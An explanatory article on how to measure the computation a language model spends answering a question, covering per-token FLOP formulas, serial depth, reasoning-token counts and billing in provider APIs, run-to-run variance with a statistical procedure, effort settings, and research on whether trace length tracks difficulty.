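# Measuring how much computation a language model devotes to a given question

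## How much arithmetic a transformer does to answer a question

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Nearly all widely used models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Answering a question with one takes arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. The amount varies greatly between questions, because some models generate a long stretch of working before they reply. People who deploy these models pay for that arithmetic and limit it, and some must also explain afterward how much went into a particular answer. There are several ways to measure it, which measure different things but all build on the steps that turn a question into an answer.

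### From a question to an answer

A transformer handles text as tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. A lookup table turns each token into a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model, and the list passes through a stack of L layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result for the current token alone. Each part adds its output to the list instead of overwriting it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*). After the last layer, an output matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. A forward pass is one run of a token position through all the layers.

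Attention is the only part of a transformer that does more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer. In each layer, the model computes three vectors for a token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when a new token arrives, so serving software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them.

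*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) describes two phases of inference, the running of a trained model. In the first, called prefill, the hardware can run the forward passes for all the prompt tokens in parallel, because those tokens are available from the start. In the second, called decode or generation, the model produces output tokens one at a time, because each forward pass needs the token that the previous one produced.

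Prefill and decode perform the same mathematical operations, but prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025), a paper on verifying the output of model providers. Decode is slower because a request needs all the weights for a single token, and reading them from memory usually takes longer than doing the arithmetic. In the simplest case of the cost model in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), the time per token is the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time.

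Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of arithmetic. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, gives the example of a model with 30 billion parameters running on sixteen of Google's TPU chips. One decode step takes at least 2.5 milliseconds when four requests share the chips and about 21 milliseconds when 256 do, although the model does the same amount of arithmetic for each request in both cases.

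A reasoning model is a language model trained to generate a reasoning trace, a text of intermediate steps, before its final answer. It generates the trace in the same decode loop as any other tokens. Many reasoning models also have an effort setting. OpenAI's developer guide lists values from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every value. OpenAI's models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and they use fewer on simple tasks even at the same setting. In an ordinary transformer, more effort of this kind means running the same layers for more tokens.

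### The cost of one token and of a whole answer

A dense model uses all N of its parameters (or weights) for every token. Each weight multiplies one number, and the product is added to a sum, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. *CWM* (2025), the technical report of an open model for research on code, derives the figure this way, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to reasoning models. The approximation leaves out small operations such as normalisation, and it slightly overcounts operations for the input table, where the model only looks up values.

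Attention adds arithmetic that involves no weights at all. At position n, a layer multiplies the query with n keys, which takes about 2dn operations, and then forms the weighted sum of n values, which takes another 2dn. Over L layers this comes to 4Ldn. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, give the same expression with the total width of the attention heads in the place of d; in most existing models the two are equal. The cost of the token at position n is then

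$$C(n) \approx 2N + 4Ldn.$$

For a prompt of P tokens and an output of T tokens, reasoning trace included, these costs add up over P + T positions. The sum 1 + 2 + … + (P+T) is close to half of (P+T)², which gives

$$C_{\text{total}} \approx 2N(P+T) + 2Ld(P+T)^2.$$

Published formulas do not all agree on the second term, the attention term. A token attends only to tokens before it, so half of the grid of token pairs is empty, but some formulas count the empty half anyway. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) identifies this as the most important discrepancy among the commonly used formulas. Counting the empty half can double the attention term, so it is worth checking whether two papers count it the same way before comparing their figures.

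Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has N = 70 billion, L = 80 and d = 8,192. The weights take 140 billion operations per token, and attention takes about 2.6 million for each position already in the context. Attention therefore adds 2.6 billion operations at position 1,000, or about 2%, and 131 billion at position 50,000, or about 94%. Near position 53,000, it begins to take more operations than the weights. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, gives a rule of thumb that puts the crossover at eight times the width, or about 64,000 tokens for a model this wide. That estimate is higher because the rule assumes somewhat more weights per layer than Llama has.

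The table gives totals for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, in trillions of operations.

| Generated tokens | Weights | Attention | Total | Relative to 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 210 | 3 | 213 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,540 | 159 | 1,699 | 8 |
| 50,000 | 7,140 | 3,409 | 10,549 | 50 |

An answer with 20 times as many generated tokens takes only about 8 times as much arithmetic, because the model processes the same prompt in both cases. Counting prompt and generated tokens together gives 11,000 to 1,500, a ratio of 7.3, and attention raises it to about 8. At very long contexts, attention accounts for most of the arithmetic. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates that the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs 0.81 × 10¹⁸ operations for the weights and 4.1 × 10¹⁸ for attention to process a million-token prompt.

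### In what sense computation per token is fixed

In a dense transformer, every token passes through the same layers and the same weights. A comma in the middle of a reasoning trace takes the same 2N operations as the digit that determines the answer. The model cannot run extra layers on a difficult token, which is what people mean when they say that computation per token is fixed. The token count is therefore the obvious first measure of how much computation an answer took.

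The most predictable exception to the rule is the growth of attention's arithmetic with context, but even that growth varies by design. Some models limit attention in some of their layers to a window of recent tokens, and many current ones use sparse attention, which skips most of the earlier positions. In both cases, the term 4Ldn overstates the arithmetic that attention requires.

Mixture-of-experts models depart from the rule in another way. Each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router sends each token to k of them, where k is typically 2 according to *How To Scale Your Model*. N in the formula must then count only the parameters active on one token, which can be a small part of the total. The amount of arithmetic still hardly varies from token to token, but the choice of weights does. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this choice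 may also depend on which other requests the server is processing. The amount of arithmetic can vary in looped models, which apply one block of layers several times, and in models with layer exit, which stop a token's forward pass early. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, reported that OpenAI uses looping in part of GPT-6 Astra.

In other exceptions, the arithmetic per token stays the same, but the number of tokens in the answer is a less reliable guide to the total arithmetic. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one parallel step and discards those that fail. The text shows no trace of the draft model's arithmetic or the arithmetic for the rejected tokens. A system can also generate N complete answers in parallel and return the best. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*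 (2025) counts all N sequences for such a system, since counting only the returned answer would give a total too low by a factor of about N. OpenAI's models have a "pro" mode that does more model work per answer than the standard mode, and OpenAI bills for the total work in that mode.

Prompt caching pushes the error the other way. Two requests that begin with the same words produce identical keys and values for those words, so a server can store them from the first request and skip that part of the prefill for the second. In a chat, where each turn extends the same text, the server only has to prefill the newest tokens. Whether to count the cached arithmetic toward a given answer is partly a matter of bookkeeping, since it did run, but earlier and for another request. The choice still affects comparisons between answers. In the worked example, if we leave out the prefill of the 1,000-token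 prompt, the 10,000-token answer takes nearly 22 times as much arithmetic as the 500-token one, up from 8 times.

### Why depth matters as well as the total

The formula counts operations regardless of their order. Order matters because in some problems each step needs the result of the one before, so the steps can't run in parallel.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this precise using circuit depth, an idea from complexity theory. They represent a computation as a circuit of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, which is also the time the computation would take with a processor for every operation. Adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of only two, since the first two additions can happen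 at once. In general, a sum of n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n, which is why the huge matrix products in a transformer contribute so little depth.

Total arithmetic can therefore grow much faster than depth as models get larger. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on the depth of a forward pass at full context length. The bound is 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model does about 27 times as much arithmetic on the weights for each token, but its depth bound is only 2.6 times as high.

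Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer at sequence length S:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17).$$

They allow a broader set of elementary operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. For the 70-billion-parameter example at 11,000 tokens, the formula gives 80 × (52 + 14 + 17), or 6,640 sequential steps, which together contain well over 140 billion operations.

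Within this limit, a forward pass can do an enormous amount of computation in parallel but rather little in sequence. A longer prompt barely lengthens the longest chain of steps, because attention can carry the output of layer 40 at one token to layer 41 at a later token, but no connection inside the network leads from layer 40 back to layer 1. When the model generates a token, that token enters at the first layer, so a computation that had run out of layers can continue through all 80 again. Processing a prompt of 10,000 tokens and generating 10,000 tokens take similar amounts of arithmetic, but the prompt allows a chain of about 6,600 steps, while the generated text allows one of roughly 65 million.

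There is some theoretical reason to think that hard problems need a longer chain of sequential computation. Under widely believed conjectures, a computer can solve some problems in a moderate number of operations even though no shallow circuit can solve them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning in Markov decision processes (a standard model of making a series of decisions when outcomes are partly random) as an example. In practice, Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of a forward pass in open models has grown slowly in recent years, while developers have added sequential computation by having models reason at greater length.

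The added depth is restricted because each return to the bottom of the stack goes through the choice of a single token, which carries very little information compared with the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. Later tokens can still use the stored keys and values, but each key or value can affect only the layer where it was computed and those above it. Both groups want to know how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down, so they stop their count at every readable token, and a longer trace adds nothing to their measure. A measure of all the computation behind an answer would continue the chain through the tokens. The chain's length is only an upper limit on the sequential computation that went into the answer, since 10,000 filler words would give the same length as 10,000 words of reasoning.

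### Three questions inside the word "effort"

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model answers a question after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which takes about 1,700 trillion operations by the formula. Suppose also that the answer would be the same if everything after the 2,000th token were removed, and that on another attempt the model reaches the same answer in 500 tokens. The effort the question took could then defensibly be measured as the computation for 10,000, 2,000 or 500 tokens, and these amounts differ by large factors.

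The executed computation is the arithmetic that actually ran. For a known model, calculating it is mostly a matter of putting N, L, d, P and T into the formula and correcting for drafts, discarded samples and caches.

The useful computation is the part of the executed computation without which the answer would have been different. To find it, an experimenter removes or changes parts of the computation and checks whether the answer changes. Useful and executed computation can differ even within a single forward pass. Llama 3.1 70B runs all 80 layers on every token, but when Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of the stack for earlier tokens, the computation on later tokens barely changed. Redundancy makes the definition hard to apply. If a model works out the same sum twice in a trace, deleting either copy alone has no effect, but deleting both may change the answer, so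 the size of the useful part can depend on what the experimenter removes together.

How much computation the question needed is even harder to measure, because it concerns computations that never ran. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short family stories and had them name the relation between two people in a single token. In a two-step story, Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The hardest stories in their main analysis took ten steps. Every layer runs on the answering token however many steps the story takes, so the computation executed at that token barely differs between easy and hard stories. Some of the larger models reached a plausible answer several layers earlier on the easier stories, but most of the smaller ones showed no such pattern.

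The minimum amount of computation a task needs generally can't be determined. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that finding the shallowest circuit equivalent to a given network is probably intractable, so they use upper bounds, which a single working example can establish. Measurements on questions also give only upper bounds. A correct answer in 500 tokens proves that 500 were enough for that model on that occasion, but 200 might have been enough too, and a different model might need a different number.

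### Two kinds of operator

How many of these questions someone can answer depends on the access they have. From here on, "operator" means whoever deploys a model and must account for its answers.

Operators who hold the weights know N, L and d, and because they run the serving software, they can log drafts, discarded samples and cache hits. They can also skip layers, cut a trace short and ask again, or use replay, in which they feed a stored prompt and output back through the model to recompute its internal states. They can therefore measure executed computation almost completely. They can also run experiments on useful computation, though these take considerable resources.

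Other operators are customers of a provider's API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model on someone else's machines. They choose the effort setting and receive the answer with a record of usage. OpenAI leaves the reasoning tokens out of the response but reports their exact number and charges for them as output tokens. Providers of closed models seldom publish N, L or d, so these customers cannot calculate the number of operations, but they can estimate the ratio between two answers from the same dense model. When the contexts are short, the ratio of total tokens is close to the ratio of operations. In the example above, the token ratio is 7.3 and the true ratio of operations is 8. This estimate assumes that the provider cached no part of either prompt, and it relies on token counts from the provider's own software.

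## Counting reasoning tokens

Counting reasoning tokens is the easiest way to measure a model's effort. Developers usually train a reasoning model to write its reasoning trace between two markers, and the serving software counts the tokens between them. Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the markers only let software separate the trace from the answer and don't improve the model's reasoning. Operators who have the weights can count the tokens themselves from stored text, while API customers rely on the number in the provider's usage record.

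### What providers report and what they bill

OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens in the usage record as `output_tokens_details.reasoning_tokens`, according to a reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, gives the equivalent field as `usage.output_tokens_details.thinking_tokens`. In Anthropic's example, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning. Both companies include reasoning tokens in the output total, so subtracting them leaves roughly the length of the visible answer.

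Google's usage record has a field called `thoughts_token_count`, which Efstathiou discusses in *2.5 Pro Preview API* on Google's developer forum. Subtracting reasoning tokens from completion tokens can go wrong here. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a user of Gemini 2.5 Flash posted a usage record with 21 completion tokens and 78 reasoning tokens. The 78 can't be part of the 21, so in that record the two numbers have to be added to get the total output.

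The same user found no reasoning field at all when calling the model through a second Google interface, which imitates OpenAI's format. That record listed 15 prompt tokens and 18 completion tokens but a total of 175, which leaves 142 tokens without a label, presumably the reasoning. Another user, in *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, posted a response that contained a short reasoning trace next to a reasoning count of zero. A missing or zero field is therefore poor evidence that no reasoning took place. (Whether a plausible count is true is a separate problem.)

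Customers can't check the reported number of reasoning tokens against the text, because they receive at most a summary, and its length doesn't indicate the length of the full trace. OpenAI returns a summary only on request, as does Google, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw trace, that a different model writes the summary, and that most recent Claude models return no reasoning text by default.

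Anthropic charges for every reasoning token the model generates, whether the customer sees a summary of the reasoning or none of it, and doesn't charge for writing the summary. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. All five companies billed reasoning tokens at the same price as output tokens.

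### What the count leaves out

A count of reasoning tokens leaves out the computation used to process the prompt and write the visible answer. It also doesn't reflect that attention takes more computation per token as the trace gets longer. A model that works through a problem in its visible answer may have a reasoning count of zero, even though it ran as many forward passes as it would have for a hidden trace of the same length.

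Reasoning tokens take more care to count when a model uses tools, because it may reason, call a search engine, and then reason again about the results. If the customer's own software runs the tool, each step is a separate request with its own usage record, so the customer has to add up the counts. Most recent Claude models also keep reasoning from previous turns in the context, and Anthropic bills it as input tokens. The reasoning count for the latest answer doesn't include these tokens, even though the model processed them again or read them from the cache.

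### Most of the output is reasoning

Despite these gaps, the count usually covers most of what the model generated. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) defines the reasoning cost share as the price of the reasoning tokens divided by the price of the whole request, and reports that reasoning often accounts for most of the spending. In the totals that Chen and colleagues published for nine benchmarks, reasoning made up about 79% of the bill for Claude Opus 4.6 and 97% for Gemini 3 Flash.

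Reasoning tokens can make up a large share of a model's output even when there is nothing to work out. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a forum user asked an OpenAI model to say "hello world". The model used 214 tokens, 192 of them for reasoning.

The length of the visible answer gives almost no indication of how much computation ran. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the same lottery question from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Both models solved it in much the same way, with visible answers of 562 and 586 tokens. But GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, about 25 times as many.

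### Why counts from different models do not compare

That example is more extreme than the general figure in the same paper, which is that one model may use up to ten times as many reasoning tokens as another (900% more) on the same query. Over all nine benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash generated 209 million reasoning tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 generated 24 million. For several reasons, this doesn't mean that Gemini did nearly nine times as much computation.

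The amount of text in a token varies between models because each developer chooses a vocabulary. A word that is one token for one model may be three for another. The computation per token also varies, because it grows with the number of active parameters.

Models also differ in how much they write for the same work. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, measured this with computer-generated puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people, changes their attributes through a series of conditional statements, and then asks about one person. The generator records the structure of every statement, so they could count the conditions a solver has to check and the changes it has to apply. They divided the output tokens by this count. The result varied about ninefold across 25 models and had little to do with model size.

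This correction works only when the amount of work can be calculated in advance, which is rarely possible for an ordinary question. Even then, Kaiser and colleagues warn that the ratios don't carry over to other benchmarks, which measure work in different units. Effort settings don't provide a common scale either. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at "high" and GPT-5 Mini at "medium", while the Gemini models in their study had no comparable setting. Only comparing counts from the same model at the same setting avoids all these problems.

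### How much the count varies between runs

The number of reasoning tokens varies from run to run, even for one model and one question, because the model samples each token at random and an early difference can change the rest of the trace. Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 AIME questions to three models six times, with the repeats on different days from the first run. For each question, they calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

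| Model | Average coefficient of variation | Largest ratio between the longest and shortest run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.38 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.13 | 2.0 |

Suppose GPT-5 Mini uses twice as many tokens on a question as it normally does on questions of that kind. If the logarithms of the token counts are roughly normally distributed, a coefficient of variation of 0.38 means that 95% of runs use between about half and twice the typical number of tokens for the question. A doubled count is therefore near the limit of what chance alone would usually produce on a question that is ordinary for the model.

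A single high token count shows that the model ran a lot of computation for that answer, but it is only weak evidence that something about the question caused it. The evidence is even weaker when an operator found the answer by picking the longest traces from a log of thousands. Most of those traces will come from questions that usually take many tokens, but some will come from ordinary questions that happened to have a long run. If the model answers those ordinary questions again, the traces will tend to be closer to their usual length.

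Temperature controls how random the sampling is, but setting it to zero doesn't solve the problem. The model then always picks the most probable token, so the count hardly changes between runs, but it is still the length of just one of many possible traces. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) also found that models at temperature zero sometimes got stuck in long loops. API customers often can't set the temperature to zero, and Anthropic's recent models accept only the default.

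### A procedure for a single question

A better estimate comes from repeating the question and comparing the result with similar questions.

1. Send the question k times with the same model version, effort setting, instructions and conversation history, and record the reasoning count of each run.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each count, then the mean and the standard deviation s of the logarithms. The standard error of the mean is s/√k.
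3. Do the same for a reference set of similar questions, and fit a line that predicts the mean logarithm from the logarithm of the prompt length P.
4. Subtract the prediction for the question of interest from its measured mean, and compare the difference with the spread of the reference questions around the line.

In symbols, if ȳ is the mean logarithm for the question, a and b are the intercept and slope of the line, and σ is the standard deviation of the reference questions around it, then

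$$r = \bar{y} - (a + b \ln P), \qquad z = r/\sigma.$$

Logarithms suit these data because token counts tend to differ by multiples and have a long tail of very high values. One very long trace can dominate an ordinary average but has much less effect on an average of logarithms. The logarithm of zero is undefined, which matters for models that can skip reasoning on easy requests. The simplest solution is to report separately the share of runs with no reasoning. Runs that hit the output limit also need a note, since their counts are only lower bounds.

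The adjustment for prompt length may matter little. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the cost of single queries across their nine benchmarks. Predictions from prompt length were off by 3.94 cents on average, hardly better than the 3.98 cents from always guessing the model's mean cost. If length has no effect in the reference set either, b will be near zero and the adjustment will do no harm.

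The choice of reference questions matters more. When Chen and colleagues instead predicted the cost from the five most similar questions, the average error fell to 3.06 cents. Similar questions therefore help somewhat in predicting cost, but not equally for all models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method explained less than 1% of the variation in cost.

#### How many runs it takes

Arthur's experiment gives an idea of how large k should be. He used 160 questions that each ask which of two explanations better connects the beginning and end of a short story, and he correlated the models' token counts with the time people took to answer. At the temperatures the models' developers recommend, he had to average 8 runs for DeepSeek-R1, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 19 for GPT-OSS-20B before the correlation settled.

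Those numbers apply to a correlation over 160 questions, not to the count for a single question. Arthur's second calculation fits the procedure better. He measured the standard deviation of the log counts for each question and solved for the number of runs, k, that brings the standard error below a fixed threshold. His figures imply a threshold of about 0.1, or an uncertainty of roughly 10% in the typical count. The median standard deviations were 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.28 for Qwen3-32B and 0.42 for GPT-OSS-20B, which require 5, 9 and 18 runs.

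By the same formula, at the average variation Chen and colleagues found for each model, GPT-5 Mini would need about 14 runs, GPT-5.2 about 6 and Gemini 3 Flash about 2. But some questions vary much more. A ninefold range within six runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9, which would require about 80 runs for the same precision. It is therefore sensible to start with about ten runs, calculate s, and add more if the standard error is still too large.

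#### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A model's logged answer to a contract question took 4,800 reasoning tokens, and an operator wants to know whether the model reasons unusually long on that question. The operator sends the 400-token prompt nine more times and gets 2,100, 3,400, 2,600, 1,900, 4,800, 2,900, 2,300, 3,700 and 2,700 reasoning tokens. The reference set is 40 other contract questions, each also run nine times, and the fitted line is 6.20 + 0.25 ln P.

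| Quantity | Logarithm | In tokens or as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the nine runs | 7.945 | 2,820 tokens |
| Standard deviation of the runs | 0.293 | |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.098 | about 10% |
| Prediction for a 400-token prompt | 7.698 | 2,200 tokens |
| Difference r | 0.247 | 1.28 times the prediction |
| Spread of the reference questions, σ | 0.35 | |
| z | 0.70 | |

The question typically takes 28% more reasoning than its type and length predict. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 60%, so the excess is probably real, though the calculation ignores the uncertainty in the fitted line. But the excess is not unusual, since a z of 0.70 means that about a quarter of comparable contract questions would exceed their prediction by at least as much. Using only the logged count, the operator would have found more than twice the predicted number of tokens and a z of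 2.2, and might well have concluded that the question was exceptionally hard for the model.

The repeated runs show how the model usually responds to the question, but the count of 4,800 tokens is still correct for the logged occasion. The runs also have to reproduce the original conditions, which is difficult if the question came up in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic notes that Claude tends to reason less per request as a conversation grows longer, so a question from the twentieth turn should not be repeated on its own in a new chat.

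### Is the effort setting a dial or a ceiling?

The procedure holds the effort setting fixed because the setting can itself change the count. How it does so depends on training. The setting usually reaches the model as a short piece of text in the prompt, and the model has learned to associate that text with a certain amount of reasoning. Raschka describes how Thinking Machines Lab trained its open model Inkling with a reward that probably looked something like

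$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda(e)\,T,$$

where T is the number of generated tokens and λ(e) is a price per token that falls as the requested effort e rises. Under this reward every token costs something, so lower effort should shorten traces of all lengths, as a dial would. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 differently. It gave a response a reward of −1 on simple checkable tasks if the response exceeded a token budget, with a smaller budget for lower effort. A model trained this way has no reason to shorten a trace that is already within the budget, so the setting should work more like a ceiling.

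Neither kind of training imposes a hard limit. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the effort setting as guidance, and both have a separate parameter that stops generation at a maximum number of output tokens. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any of the visible answer appears. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes an older control, which let customers set a number of reasoning tokens, as "a target rather than a strict cap".

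Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested the reasoning-effort setting on GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open models from OpenAI. They ran six sets of reasoning problems at low, medium and high effort, with the temperature at zero. On arithmetic, the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low. The differences were larger on logic problems and on questions about relations, where traces are generally longer, but still small compared with the differences between types of problem. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit on reasoning tokens, and that training determines how the model distributes tokens within that limit.

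Their data would also fit a dial if traces for two-digit additions are already about as short as the model ever makes them, since a dial could not shorten them further. Distinguishing a dial from a ceiling would require the distribution of trace lengths on harder problems, not just average counts. A ceiling would cut off only the longest traces, while a dial would shift all of them.

The effort setting had a clear effect in other tests. Raschka reports that responses from the GPT-OSS models, which Hu and Wang also tested, get longer as the effort level rises. Wani and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at its "high" and "xhigh" settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Their efficiency scores imply that the model generated about 1.7 times as many tokens at "xhigh", while accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B at low and high effort on his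 story questions. With high effort, accuracy rose from 54% to 69% on the third of the questions that people found hardest, but did not improve on the easiest third.

These results suggest that the setting matters most on questions where the model has room to reason for longer, and hardly at all on simple arithmetic. The setting also seems to do more than limit the length of reasoning. Anthropic says its models often skip reasoning on simple requests at low effort but reason on most requests that benefit from it at high effort, and a length limit alone would not make a model skip a short trace. The effect is probably stronger in some models than others, since their developers trained the settings in different ways.

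The effort setting therefore can't replace the reasoning token count, but an operator should store the two together, because a count of 5,000 may be ordinary at one setting and exceptional at another. OpenAI's newer models allow a customer to change the effort in the middle of a conversation, but the effort field in each response still shows the setting of the original request. An operator who relies on that field could compare a high-effort answer with a low-effort reference set.

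## What makes a reasoning trace longer

Hard questions tend to produce longer reasoning traces, and several groups of researchers have measured how strong the tendency is. Other features of a question also lengthen traces, including some that make the question easier. So even if an operator repeats a question and finds that its traces really are longer than those of similar questions, the question may not be harder.

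### Token counts and human response times

Testing the link between difficulty and trace length requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used human response times. They gave the same problems to volunteers and to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and compared the volunteers' times with the number of reasoning tokens the model produced.

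The study covered seven kinds of task:

- arithmetic written in digits
- arithmetic written in words
- syllogisms
- judging whether statements are consistent
- working out relations between things
- intuitive judgments about causes
- the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid

In posts about the results, de Varda (2025) reported that token counts and people's response times had an average correlation of 0.57 within a task, and that the averages for the seven tasks had a correlation of 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

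The correlation of 0.97 is impressive even with only seven points, since the usual 95% confidence interval would start at about 0.8. But it is not much use for judging a single question, because most operators can tell without a token count that a grid puzzle takes more work than a sum.

The within-task correlation is the relevant one, and it is much weaker. At 0.57, token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed after taking logarithms, a problem whose trace is longer than 84% of the traces for problems of its kind has about a 76% chance of taking people longer than the typical problem of that kind. The correlation is even weaker for some tasks. Arthur cites 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning from the same study, and at 0.27 the chance falls to 61%.

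### Three objections and the replies

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. In one of them, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that nobody had shown that the tokens contribute to the model's answers. They ran GPT-OSS-120B on six of the tasks at several effort settings, and in one condition they removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. They also compared sums of one-digit and two-digit numbers, using 12 problems from the original study. People took longer on the two-digit sums, but the model used about the same number of tokens for both.

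Vankov and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to be wordy because its training data pairs harder problems with longer worked solutions. It may reproduce those lengths without computing more in response to difficulty. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and capture the main dimensions of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang cite this reply when they say that trace length grows with complexity, but from a minimum length that the model produces even for trivial sums such as 2 + 2.

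If a model gives the same answers without a trace, the questions needed little or no written reasoning, however much computation the model used to write one. The accuracy result is still compatible with the original correlation, because the traces could be longer for the harder questions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that trace length doesn't measure how much computation a question needed, but much weaker evidence that it isn't a sign of relative difficulty.

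In a letter, Y. Hu raised a different problem, that the trace may influence later tokens without representing how the model reaches its answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to reflect the amount of computation. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is correct.

This is a weak objection to counting forward passes, because a nonsensical sentence takes as many as a sensible one of the same length. It matters more to an operator who reads a trace to learn why it is long, since a passage that begins "this is a tricky question" may have little to do with what made the model continue.

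In the remaining letter, Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can show correlated behavior without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is still worth explaining. They place it at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which concerns what a problem demands of an efficient solver rather than the steps the solver takes.

An operator can use the correlation without settling that dispute, but the evidence covers only tasks similar to those researchers have tested. Knowing the mechanism would give some reason to expect the same correlation on new kinds of question, such as contract review or medical coding.

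### Follow-up tests with sums and short stories

Hu and Wang tested arithmetic again with a larger set of 168 problems, half written in digits and half in words. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition against subtraction, no carry against a carry, two numbers against three, and one-digit numbers against two-digit numbers. With two formats and two models, this gave 16 comparisons at each of three effort settings, or 48 in total. The harder problems had longer traces on average in 47 of them. The exception was one-digit against two-digit problems in words, for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, where the averages were almost equal.

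The count of 47 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it seems. The three effort settings reuse the same problems, and the setting barely changed the length of arithmetic traces, so there are closer to 16 separate results than 48. The count also doesn't measure the size of the differences. Adding three numbers instead of two clearly lengthened traces, but the effect of a carry was not statistically significant when Hu and Wang pooled the data from the two models.

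People were reliably slower on sums with a carry when the problem was written in digits, but not when it was written in words. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to show the same pattern at all three settings. Hu and Wang argue that a general habit of wordiness would not produce such a specific match.

These comparisons do not rule out a more specific habit. A model that has learned to write one line for each number and another for each carry would also produce longer traces for the harder sums, even if it could have answered without writing anything.

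Better evidence against simple copying comes from earlier work by Hu and other colleagues on distillation, in which a student model learns by imitating a teacher's traces. Hu and Wang report that the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 in the teachers to 0.34 in the students, although the students still wrote long traces. If the correlation came only from copying the lengths of worked solutions, models trained by copying should show it at least as strongly. However, the students may also have been less capable in general, which could lower the correlation by itself. Either way, trace length is probably a poorer sign of difficulty in a distilled model than in its teacher.

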